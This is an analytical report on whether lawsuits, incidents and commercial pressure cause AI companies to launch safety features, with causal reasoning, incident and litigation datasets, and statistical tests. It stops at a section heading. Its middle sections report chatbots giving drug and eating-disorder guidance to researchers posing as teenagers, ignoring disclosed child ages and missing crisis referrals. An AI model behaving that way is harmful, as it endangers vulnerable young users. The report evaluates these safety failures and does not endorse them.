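# Did incidents, lawsuits or customers cause AI companies to launch safety features?

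## What does it mean to say that pressure caused a safety feature?

AI companies launch many of their safety features soon after a publicised harm, a lawsuit or a run of complaints. Observers tend to credit the pressure, while the companies tend to say they were already working on the features.

The parental controls on OpenAI's ChatGPT are a well-known case. The family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI for wrongful death on 26 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI launched the controls 34 days later (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* described the launch as coming "in the wake of mounting pressure". Yet OpenAI had written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it began building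 tools for families "earlier this year".

Both accounts could be true, since a company can start a feature for one reason and finish it for another. Whether the suit caused the controls depends partly on facts about OpenAI and partly on what "caused" means, and the facts are of little use until we define the word.

### The terms

A safety feature is a change that a company makes to an AI product, or to the rules for using it, to reduce harm. Examples include parental controls, software that estimates a user's age, and messages that refer users to a crisis line. The launch is the date the feature becomes available to users, which may be well after the announcement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, said that parental controls would come "soon", and they launched 34 days later. The launch is usually the better date for measuring how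 quickly a company responded, because a company can write an announcement in an afternoon, although a public promise does give it a new reason to deliver.

An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. The system's role is often disputed. OpenAI denied in a court filing that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That dispute matters less to the question of pressure than it would to a jury, because customers and investors read the reports long before a court rules.

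Commercial pressure is the money, customers or reputation that a company can expect to lose if it does not act. Each possible loss is weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million judgment counts as $5 million, not including legal fees and cancelled subscriptions.

Commercial pressure includes private lawsuits but not legal duties. A private suit attaches a financial cost to harm but lets the company decide whether to change the product, settle without changing it, or fight. A statute that requires parental controls removes that choice, so compliance shows nothing about what the company's customers and creditors would have led it to do. The economist Steven Shavell made the same distinction in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which treats liability and regulation as separate ways to control the risk of accidents.

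The line between regulation and commercial pressure is not always clear. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the Raines asked for damages and for a court order that would make OpenAI verify ages and provide parental controls. If a judge granted the order, the controls would become a legal duty. Until then, the request is part of the suit's expected cost. Suits by public officials are harder to classify. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. An attorney general who accuses a company of breaking the law is doing something close to a regulator's work, so the eight belong with regulation and the five with commercial pressure, even if OpenAI's finance department would record all thirteen the same way.

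### With the pressure and without it

In the most common philosophical account, a cause is something that makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern version to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the difference must be from "what would have happened without it", which is called the counterfactual.

Statisticians write the same idea in symbols. Take one company, and let *Y* be 1 if a certain feature is available by a certain date and 0 if it is not. Write *Y*₁ for the outcome if somebody sues the company and *Y*₀ for the outcome if nobody does. The effect of the suit on that company is

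*Y*₁ − *Y*₀.

If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are both 1, the company would have had the feature anyway, so the suit had no effect. If *Y*₁ is 1 and *Y*₀ is 0, the suit caused the feature. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same company at the same time, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The Raines did sue, so *Y*₁ is on the public record, but we have to infer *Y*₀.

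Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. The first is to assume that the company would have stayed as it was without the lawsuit, so that its behavior before the suit shows what it would have done without one. People make the same assumption when they flick a switch and conclude that they turned on the light. The inference fails if the light was already going on and off by itself. AI companies change their products constantly, so a change that follows a lawsuit might have happened anyway. The second way is to compare many companies, some under pressure and some not, and estimate the average effect, which doesn't show the effect on any one company.

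"Without the suit" could also mean two different things. It could describe a world in which Raine died, newspapers reported it and the family never sued, or one in which he did not die. Lewis's rule was to hold the past fixed until just before the supposed cause. Under that rule, removing the suit of 26 August leaves in place the death in April, the earlier reports about other users, and whatever OpenAI's engineers had built by that summer. The suit might then have had a small effect even if the incidents together had a large one. People who say that "pressure" caused a launch often switch between these two claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

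An event can have several causes in this sense, and crediting one does not diminish another. A match lights because somebody strikes it and because there is oxygen in the room. People mention the striking rather than the oxygen because oxygen is normally present, a habit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) discusses at length. Similarly, a reporter who names the lawsuit and an executive who names the product plan may each have identified a real cause of the same launch.

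### Origin, timing and form

The simple test (would the feature exist without the suit?) fails when a second cause would have produced the same result. Suppose a company launches a feature after one family sues, but another family would have sued a month later with the same result. The feature would then exist either way, so the test implies that the first suit didn't cause it, which seems false.

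*Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) addresses the same difficulty with an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it an instant before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Lewis therefore widens the test so that something also counts as a cause if, without it, the effect would have come at a different time or in a different manner.

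The wider test separates three things that pressure may change about a safety feature: whether it exists (origin), when it arrives (timing) and what it does (form).

A lawsuit can change when a feature launches without affecting its origin or form. In an invented example, a company approves a setting in May that lets parents block a chatbot at night, and schedules it for the following March. In October a family sues over an unrelated conversation. Managers move engineers over from another project, and the setting launches in November exactly as designed. Without the suit, it would have launched four months later. The headline "Company adds night-time block after lawsuit" would be accurate about the order of events, but most readers would take it to mean that the company created the setting because of the suit.

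Whether the suit appears to have caused the setting in this case depends on the cut-off date. If *Y* records whether the setting is available by the end of December, then *Y*₁ is 1 and *Y*₀ is 0, so the suit looks like the whole explanation. If *Y* records whether it is available by the end of April, both are 1 and the suit looks irrelevant. Any claim that a suit "produced" a feature therefore needs to include a date.

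Lewis admitted that the wider test counts too many things as causes, since almost everything that happens before an event slightly alters its time or manner. Even a distant planet tugs very slightly on Suzy's rock. He replied that people may ignore negligible differences. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone who claims pressure changed the timing of a launch needs to state by how much. A legislator might care about a lawsuit that gave teenagers four extra months of protection but not about one that brought a launch forward by two days, though both would be causes in Lewis's sense.

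### One launch, or launches in general

"The Raine suit caused the launch of parental controls" is a claim about one case, while "Lawsuits cause AI companies to launch safety features" is a general claim. American courts are familiar with this distinction. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a reference manual on scientific evidence, separates general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a particular person.

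Even if pressure caused one company to launch a safety feature, it may not generally have that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree, rebounds and drops into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees is generally a poor way to get one. Similarly, a lawsuit might speed up the launch of a feature that one company had already half built, even if most lawsuits did not change the defendants' plans.

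Knowing that something has an effect in general also doesn't settle whether it caused a particular outcome, though the remaining uncertainty can be measured. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes an imaginary well-run trial in which 30% of people with a headache recover within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 12% recover if they don't. Ann took aspirin and recovered, but the trial doesn't settle whether the aspirin caused her recovery.

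Think of 100 people like Ann who all take the drug. Thirty recover. Without the drug, 12 of the 100 would have recovered. At most, all 12 are among the 30, so at least 18 of the 30 owe their recovery to the aspirin, which is 60%. But the trial cannot show that the 12 are among the 30. They might all be people whom aspirin stops from recovering, odd as that sounds, and in that case all 30 owe their recovery to the drug. The probability that aspirin cured Ann therefore lies somewhere between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range. The lower limit follows from a short formula,

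1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the risk ratio, the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it (here 30/12, or 2.5).

If 30% of sued companies launched a feature within two months, compared with 12% of otherwise identical companies that weren't sued, then the probability that the lawsuit caused any one of the sued companies' launches is at least 60%. Whenever the ratio of the two rates is above 2, the lawsuit more likely than not caused the launch. Dawid and colleagues caution that a ratio below 2 does not mean the lawsuit probably made no difference. The probability that it did may still be above one half, and the statistics cannot show whether it is.

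*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) likewise holds that the average effect is "not enough" to answer a question about one case, and it uses information about the steps between cause and effect. For a product launch, those steps might include a changed schedule, a new budget line or the minutes of a meeting.

### Confounders and mediators

The aspirin figures come from an imagined experiment that assigns the drug at random. Lawsuits against AI companies aren't random, so a confounder could explain why they go together with safety features. A confounder is a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that they occur together without one causing the other. Growth in the number of teenage users could be one. More teenagers on a chatbot means more chances of harm, and so more lawsuits. It also means more parents among the customers, and so more reason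 to build tools for families. Companies with many young users would then face more lawsuits and launch more controls even if the lawsuits had no effect on their decisions.

Confounding can greatly distort an association without accounting for all of it. In a French study that Dawid and colleagues discuss, the odds ratio linking the diabetes drug benfluorex to heart valve disease was 40.1 in the raw data. Adjusting for body mass, diabetes and the use of another drug reduced it by more than half, to 17.1, but did not eliminate the association.

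A mediator is a step through which a cause works. Suppose a child is harmed, legislators respond with a law that requires age checks, and a company adds age checks to comply. The law is a mediator between the incident and the feature. An analyst who treated the law as a rival explanation and subtracted its effect would wrongly conclude that the incident did nothing. A law that legislators would have passed anyway, however, would be a rival explanation. The example also shows why "incidents cause safety features" and "commercial pressure causes safety features" are separate claims, since the incident caused the feature but the company need not have feared losing money or customers.

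One cause can also have two opposing effects. A lawsuit might speed up a launch by creating bad publicity, but also delay it because lawyers want nothing changed while the case is open. If the two effects roughly balanced, a comparison across companies would find no average effect, even though lawsuits were often changing launch dates.

### What hangs on the answer

Legislators have to decide how far they can leave safety to courts and customers. In Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), liability alone gives companies too little reason to take care, because some that cause harm are never sued and others cannot pay in full. Regulation alone also falls short because regulators lack perfect information, and using both is generally best. The model does not estimate how weak the incentive is in any particular industry, but evidence about safety feature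 launches could help to do so.

If lawsuits cause companies to build safety features they would not otherwise have built, liability is producing safeguards that no law requires. If lawsuits affect only timing, companies would have launched the safeguards anyway, and the benefit is some months of earlier protection, plus whatever the company builds on the early version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), for example, lists parental controls among the foundations of that later product. If lawsuits shape the form of features, those features will suit the harms that lead people to sue, and a harm spread thinly over millions of users may not lead anyone to sue. Pressure from buyers has a similar limit. A school can get a safeguard without going to court by refusing to buy a chatbot that lacks it, but it can ask only for protection against dangers it knows about.

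Knowing what caused a safety feature also matters for judging safety research. In the same post that described its work for families, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI trains these models with a method it calls deliberative alignment, and reports that they apply safety guidelines more consistently. But the models already existed, and a company can put an existing method to a new use under pressure without anybody learning anything new. Counting the products that use such methods can therefore overstate progress in safety research.

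Better evidence of a research advance would be that a method scores higher on the same test than it did a year ago, or costs less to run. If neither its score nor its cost has changed and adoption still rises, pressure becomes the more likely explanation. Often research and pressure will both have played a part, because even a company facing a lawsuit can't deploy a method that nobody has invented. Separating their effects requires asking what would have happened without the pressure and what would have happened without the research.

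## What records exist of incidents, lawsuits and launches?

To test whether pressure causes AI companies to launch safety features, a researcher needs dated lists of incidents, lawsuits and launches. Several groups publish lists of incidents, and researchers have begun to catalogue lawsuits. Records of launches are harder to find. Researchers at the London School of Economics have counted child-safety changes at online platforms, but anyone studying AI products has to assemble most of the list from company posts, help pages and news reports.

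### Incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) drew on three public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects press and public reports of AI failures and gives each incident a standard identifier. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers simpler automated systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the world's news in near real time. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

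The three databases define an incident differently, and the same event can appear in more than one. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove these duplicates. Of their 9,705 entries, 1,200 come from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD, so the pooled figures mostly reflect the OECD's data.

The researchers used one news article for each entry and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, read it and list everything anyone did in response to the incident. The model found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more entries, which left 6,893 entries. The model then gave each one up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response, grouped into eight categories.

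Two categories account for most of the labels. Operational process controls, such as investigations and monitoring, make up 30.4% to 34.6% of labels, depending on the collection. Transparency and accountability controls, such as incident reports and complaint channels, make up 26.1% to 29.7%. Popchanovska and colleagues also counted how many entries contain each of the response types they added to an older classification.

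| Type of response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | 33.5–44.6% |
| Incident investigation (an operational process control) | 30.1–42.8% |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and supportive measures (a transparency and accountability control) | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% |

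The remaining two categories are governance controls and technical controls. Popchanovska and colleagues expect both to be under-represented because companies rarely publish their engineering fixes or internal policy changes. The legal category is probably over-represented because lawsuits and fines are public, and denial is probably under-represented because companies that stay silent rarely make the news.

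These categories don't fit the question of attribution very well. The legal category includes the filing of a lawsuit, which puts pressure on a company rather than recording its response. About 24% of the classified entries have the label for courts and law enforcement, so treating all the dataset's "responses" as company actions would count many causes as effects. Corrective and restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature, are the closest to safety features, and they appear in at most a quarter of entries.

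Even there, the label can connect a change to the wrong event. One entry concerns a study in which ChatGPT gave instructions on drug use and eating disorders to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. The article also mentioned that OpenAI would start reminding users to take breaks, and the entry got the restriction label. But the article presented the reminders as OpenAI's response to wider criticism of how ChatGPT treats people in distress, not to that study. Another entry concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having killed two of his sons. Its restriction label came from a passage about Apple, which had suspended a news summary tool in the UK.

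Because the dataset uses one article per incident, it also misses later developments. For incidents from the AI Incident Database, that article is the first report linked to the incident. The entry on Adam Raine's death records that OpenAI said it was working to strengthen protections for teenagers, but not the parental controls it later launched. So the dataset shows what companies promise in the first days better than what they eventually build.

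Popchanovska and colleagues warn that companies may never have carried out the responses recorded in the dataset. Journalists often describe a plan in the same language as a finished change, and the labels do not distinguish between them. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and classified 86.7% as faithful. Most of the errors dropped a hedge or an attribution, which can make a company's stated plan look like something it did. Labeling also involves judgment, and two people who independently labeled 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81.

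For a study of why companies launched safety features, the collections are most useful as a list of dated incidents. The researcher has to find out separately what the company did after each one.

### Lawsuits

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched a US government archive of federal court opinions, in which judges explain their rulings. They found 727 opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The other 559 date from 2006 to 2026, and the number has more than doubled since 2023.

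The largest group, 217 opinions, is about AI as a tool in legal proceedings. Typically, someone had filed a document written by a chatbot and the judge objected. Intellectual property is second with 135 opinions. That is 28.79% of the 469 opinions Yu and Hutson use to calculate topic shares, or 24.15% of all 559. Excluding the opinions about legal proceedings raises intellectual property's share to 39%.

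Yu and Hutson compared these topics with the harms in the AI Incident Database, and the two distributions look very different.

| Kind of harm | Share of court opinions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property (nearest match among incidents: devaluation of human effort) | 28.79% | 0.20% |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 4.69% | 14.88% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | No clear counterpart | 26.42% |
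| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | No clear counterpart | 8.50% |

The 0.20% is just two incidents. Some of the gap exists because courts sort disputes by legal claim, while the database sorts incidents by harm. A single coder matched the categories, and another might have paired them differently, but closing a gap of that size would take a great deal of recoding.

Yu and Hutson's explanation is that people sue where the law gives them a claim. Copyright and patent holders have well-established rights, but someone who suspects that an algorithm discriminated against them may have to prove intent, which is hard when nobody outside the company can inspect the system. Other cases end before a judge considers the harm, because the user agreed to arbitration or because Section 230, a US statute, protects platforms from liability for other people's content. In *Force v. Facebook*,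 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithm, so it never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm.

A rising count of "AI lawsuits" is therefore weak evidence of rising pressure to build safety features. A publisher's lawsuit over training data, for example, gives a company no reason to add parental controls. Harmful conduct, with 38 opinions, is the category closest to the cases that prompt such features, but even it includes a dispute over a railway's track monitoring and another over an unpaid bill for an AI service. A study of what caused companies to launch safety features should count lawsuits by the harm they allege.

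It should also count lawsuits from the day of filing. An opinion may come months or years after a suit begins, and a suit that settles early may never produce one, though it could still have put pressure on the company. Yu and Hutson's data also exclude state courts. A search of federal opinions therefore misses the best-known case about chatbots and teenagers, which the Raines filed in a California state court.

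George Washington University keeps a database of AI litigation that is better suited to this purpose because it tracks suits as people file them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cleaned and filtered it for *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI. They removed four duplicates from its 415 entries. Of the remaining 411, 217 involved generative AI or similarly advanced systems, and plaintiffs filed 173 of those between 2023 and 2025. The filter was deliberately broad, and the 173 include copyright cases.

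### Counts and use

Even a perfect count of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the products. If a chatbot's users increase tenfold and its incidents double, incidents per user have fallen by 80%. Growth in use is also a likely confounder, because it could lead to both more incidents and more safety features.

Trout and colleagues tried to construct something like the road-safety statistic of deaths per mile driven. For use, one of their measures was the amount that businesses spend on access to the leading AI models, which grew about 25-fold between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the relevant incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled. To compare them, divide the growth in incidents or lawsuits by the growth in spending. For lawsuits,

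3 ÷ 25 = 0.12,

so there were about 12% as many lawsuits per dollar of spending in 2025 as in 2023. The exact figures in the report are 12.1% for lawsuits and 8.7% for incidents.

Business spending is an odd denominator for these large declines, because most of the incidents involve consumers, and free accounts add nothing to business spending. Trout and colleagues combined several measures of incidents and several of use, including the number of people who use ChatGPT and Gemini. The resulting ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Removing any one data source gave a figure between 11.2% and 30.9%. The only comparison within a single company gave a much smaller decline. OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about an eighth.

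It is fairly certain that the ratio fell. It did so in 44 of the 45 combinations of data that Trout and colleagues tried, and missing figures for 2023 largely explain the exception. The size of the fall is much less certain. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would make the technology look safer than it is. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in whether people think those risks are insurable.

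Incidents per user is the right measure of whether a product has become more dangerous. But managers have to deal with the total number of lawsuits, and three times as many lawsuits cost more to defend no matter how many customers the company has gained. A $5 million judgment does matter less to a company whose revenue has grown 25-fold. A study of commercial pressure therefore needs the raw counts, some measure of use and, ideally, the company's revenue.

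### How to code a launch

No ready-made list of launches exists, so researchers have to decide what to record about each one. They need at least the date the company announced the feature, the date it shipped, the regions and users it covers, and whether it is on by default or optional. Even a well-documented launch, such as that of OpenAI's parental controls, takes a lot of work to record.

OpenAI's post of 29 September 2025 described the controls as available to all ChatGPT users from that day. But the technology site Thurrott reproduced a message from OpenAI on the same day which said that they were available on the web, with mobile "soon". A family that used ChatGPT only on a phone would have had to wait. "All users" also meant something narrower in practice. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Parental Controls to Help Protect Kids* (2025), parents needed accounts of their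 own and teenagers had to opt in. A record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and feature | OpenAI, parental controls for ChatGPT |
| Announced | 26 August 2025, as coming "soon" |
| Shipped | 29 September 2025 on the web; mobile later |
| Region | No limit in the announcement, which refers to "all ChatGPT users" |
| Users covered | Teenagers aged 13 or over who link their account to a parent's |
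| Default or optional | Optional; the teenager must agree and can unlink at any time |
| Later changes | Controls for the Sora video app, 30 September 2025; further alerts and a Study Mode setting, dates to be established |
| Withdrawn | No; still in use in October 2026 |

The "later changes" field is there because companies edit their posts. A later copy of OpenAI's announcement describes a setting for Study Mode and an alert that tells parents when OpenAI bans their teenager for violent activity, but it still contains the original sentence about availability "starting today". A researcher who read only that copy could easily date the newer features to September 2025, a few weeks after the Raine lawsuit, and attribute them to the lawsuit. Archived copies can help researchers avoid this mistake by showing what the post contained on earlier dates.

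Region matters because a company may change a product in only one country. In 2023 OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it that spring. Without a region field, a reader of the record could think OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT everywhere.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as one launch. The parental controls include quiet hours, content settings and safety notifications, which could be recorded as one launch or three. Companies can announce features together or separately, so a count of launches partly depends on how they choose to announce them.

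The finished list could be biased because companies make many safety changes without announcing them, such as retraining a model to handle a dangerous question better. If companies are more willing to announce changes while the press is criticising them, announced launches will cluster after incidents even if the underlying work proceeds at a steady pace. That would make pressure seem to have more effect than it does.

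A feature released in stages has no single launch date. Suppose a company gives a feature to 5% of its users on 1 June, a family sues on 15 June, and everyone has the feature by 1 July. The launch came before the lawsuit if it is dated to 1 June, but after it if dated to 1 July. It is safest to record both dates and check whether the conclusion changes.

Lists that researchers compile later tend to omit withdrawn features, because help pages describe only the current product. If companies quietly drop some of the features they launch under pressure, a list of the remaining ones will understate how often pressure leads to a launch and overstate how long the results last. Restrictions can also be short-lived. Popchanovska and colleagues report that, after readers found errors, the technology site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles. By February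 it was reportedly preparing to start again.

### Whether the feature works

Even a complete record of launches would not show that anyone was safer, because companies can launch features that do little or write rules they do not enforce.

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity enforce their own age limits. All five chatbots' policies exclude children under 13, although Google makes an exception for parent-supervised accounts. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated experiments, including 720 in which the software posed as a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some messages stated the child's age or school grade, while others hinted at it through misspelled arithmetic questions or requests for children's television programs. After each message, the software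 asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, it asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

When a user explicitly said they were a child, the chatbots guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of cases in short chats and 99% in longer ones. A single hint about age led to a correct guess 19% of the time, and a series of six hints did so 42% of the time. The chatbots did not block the user in any of the 720 experiments. In two of them, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around but did not mention parental consent.

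All the experiments were run without logging in, because a separate account for each would have been impractical. They therefore did not test safeguards that depend on an account, including parental controls. They show that a child could avoid those safeguards by not signing in.

The technology already existed to recognise a child who says "i am 9 years old". Figueira and colleagues wrote instructions that told a Gemini model to keep track of the user's likely age and end the chat if it became confident that the user was under 13. This version blocked 59 of 60 short chats in which the child had disclosed an age or grade. A commercial service would also have to avoid blocking adults by mistake and handle appeals, so the companies may have had reasons for holding back.

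Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology, ran a different kind of test on ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published that October, reports on more than 4,000 prompts. The testers examined ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, they confirmed that the same kinds of accounts were in the new mode, then repeated the prompts.

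Some protections worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal to engage in explicit sexual role-play, but the alerts to parents were much less reliable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during days of testing, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and reported that some protections had worsened since the launch.

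OpenAI disputed the findings in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), arguing that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The institute checked that its accounts were in teen mode, which partly answers this objection, but an account could be in teen mode before every alert was working. ABC News also noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, which makes a bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely. The before-and-after design also has a weakness, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, which could have caused any improvement or decline.

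The missing alerts matter for attribution whichever side is right about the timing. A researcher who codes ChatGPT for Teens as a launch on 18 August would credit OpenAI with parental notifications from that day. But the notifications were not fully active until some time later if OpenAI's objection is correct, and a parent who linked a new account could not rely on them at all if the institute is correct. The record needs another field for independent tests, with the date of each test and the kind of account used.

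## Do launches follow incidents more often than chance would produce?

If incidents are frequent, nearly every safety feature will launch soon after one, including features that companies planned long before. A launch three weeks after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident caused it until we know the base rate, which is how often launches would follow incidents that closely if the two were unrelated.

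### The base rate

Suppose *n* incidents happen on random days of the year, and a company launches a feature on another random day. The chance that a particular incident fell in the *w* days before the launch is *w*/365, so the chance that it didn't is 1 − *w*/365. The chance that all *n* incidents missed the window is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, which is very close to exp(−*nw*/365) when the window is a small part of the year. The chance that at least one incident fell in the window is whatever remains:

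1 − exp(−*nw*/365).

Here *nw*/365 is the average number of incidents in *w* days. With 30 incidents a year and a 30-day window, the average is about 2.5, and the chance of no incidents is 8%. So 92% of launches would follow an incident within a month even if no company responded to one.

| Incidents a year | Window | Chance that a random launch falls within the window |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 days | 28% |
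| 4 | 180 days | 86% |
| 30 | 7 days | 44% |
| 30 | 30 days | 92% |
| 362 | 7 days | 99.9% |

The last row uses a real count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives 149 for 2023, and the yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the totals may change. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the half-year to January 2026. That is nearly 11 a day, so a launch on any date would follow one.

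Most of those incidents have nothing to do with the company that launched the feature, but counting only a company's own incidents hardly helps for the largest companies, because they have so many. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents since 2016 to the financial filings of the companies involved. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 matched incidents, an average of roughly 27 a year each. At that rate, 89% of a company's launches would come within 30 days after one of its own incidents by chance alone. OpenAI was not in the matched sample because it didn't file with the US securities regulator, but the paper links it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

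The base rate is low enough to be useful only if we count just the few incidents a year serious enough to put pressure on a company.

### A test against chance

Suppose that four major incidents happen in a year, companies launch 24 safety features, and 12 of the launches come within 30 days after a major incident. If launches and incidents were unrelated, each launch would have a 28% chance of coming within 30 days after one, so we would expect about 6.7 such launches (24 × 0.28).

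Twelve matches is well above the 6.7 expected by chance, but chance would sometimes produce 12 or more. A binomial test calculates how often this would happen if each of the 24 launches independently had a 28% chance of matching an incident. The p-value is about 0.02, which means that unrelated launches would match the incidents at least this well about one time in fifty. The p-value is one-sided because it counts only results with more matches than expected.

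Such a result would show an association in time between major incidents and launches, but not what caused any particular launch. It does allow a rough estimate of how many launches the incidents affected. If the incidents only brought forward launches that would have come anyway, there would still have been 24 launches without them, and we would expect about 6.7 of those in the windows. The incidents would then have moved about 5.3 of the 12 launches in the windows, or 44%. If the incidents instead produced extra features, the best guide to the normal rate is the 12 launches in the other 72% of the year. At that rate we would expect 4.7 launches in the windows, so about 7.3 of the 12 there, or 61%, would be extra. Nobody could tell from the dates which launches were moved or extra, and both estimates assume that no third factor brought incidents and launches together.

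*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) applied a test of this kind to 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics. About 20% of the epidemics came within a month after a flood in the same country, but only about 7% of the floods were followed by an epidemic within a month. Both rates were higher than chance would explain.

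The same two rates could differ for AI. In the example, half of the launches followed a major incident, but all 12 might have followed the same one. In that case, no launch would have followed the other three major incidents, which matters to anyone who hopes that incidents will make companies safer.

### What breaks the test

The binomial test assumes that incidents and launches each fall on independent random days, but incidents come in clusters. One widely reported case can lead journalists to look for others and lawyers to find more clients. If incidents were independent and happened at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly count would roughly equal its mean. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in its data on self-driving cars and deepfakes.

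Clustering matters because it changes how much of the year the windows cover. If the four major incidents were at least 30 days apart, their 30-day windows would cover 120 days, or 33% of the year. We would then expect 7.9 matches by chance, and the p-value for 12 would be 0.06. If the incidents came in two pairs, with a week between the incidents in each pair, the windows would overlap and cover only 74 days. The p-value would then be about 0.001. The 28% in the original test is an average over all the ways four random dates could fall, so a researcher who knows the actual dates should count the days covered instead.

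Launches cluster too, because companies often announce several features together. Suppose the 24 launches came as six announcements of four features each. Then "12 of 24" becomes three of six announcements, and the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Donges and colleagues warn that their binomial formula works only when the events being tested are usually much further apart than the window is long. With 24 launches a year, the average gap is 15 days, half the length of a 30-day window.

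The test also fails if the researcher chooses the window after seeing the data, because they could easily find reasons to prefer one that includes a case they already know about. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, so the best-known case in the field counts as a match with a 35-day window but not with a 30-day one.

The choice of "major" incidents creates the same problem. People tend to remember an incident as major partly because a company visibly responded to it. Suppose two more incidents that year were just as serious, but no launches followed within a month. With six incidents instead of four, we would expect 9.3 matches by chance, and the p-value for 12 matches would rise to 0.18. Leaving out those two incidents would make the result look significant.

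Finally, launch dates depend partly on the time of year. Companies save features for product events and release tools for teenagers around the start of the school year. If incidents involving teenagers also become more common when school starts, the two will coincide every autumn without either causing the other. Donges and colleagues had the same problem when they studied floods and epidemics. They found an association at delays of up to three months and another at nine to thirteen months. They caution that the second might arise because floods and epidemics both cluster in the rainy season, so that a flood in one season precedes an unrelated epidemic in the next.

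### Shifting the dates

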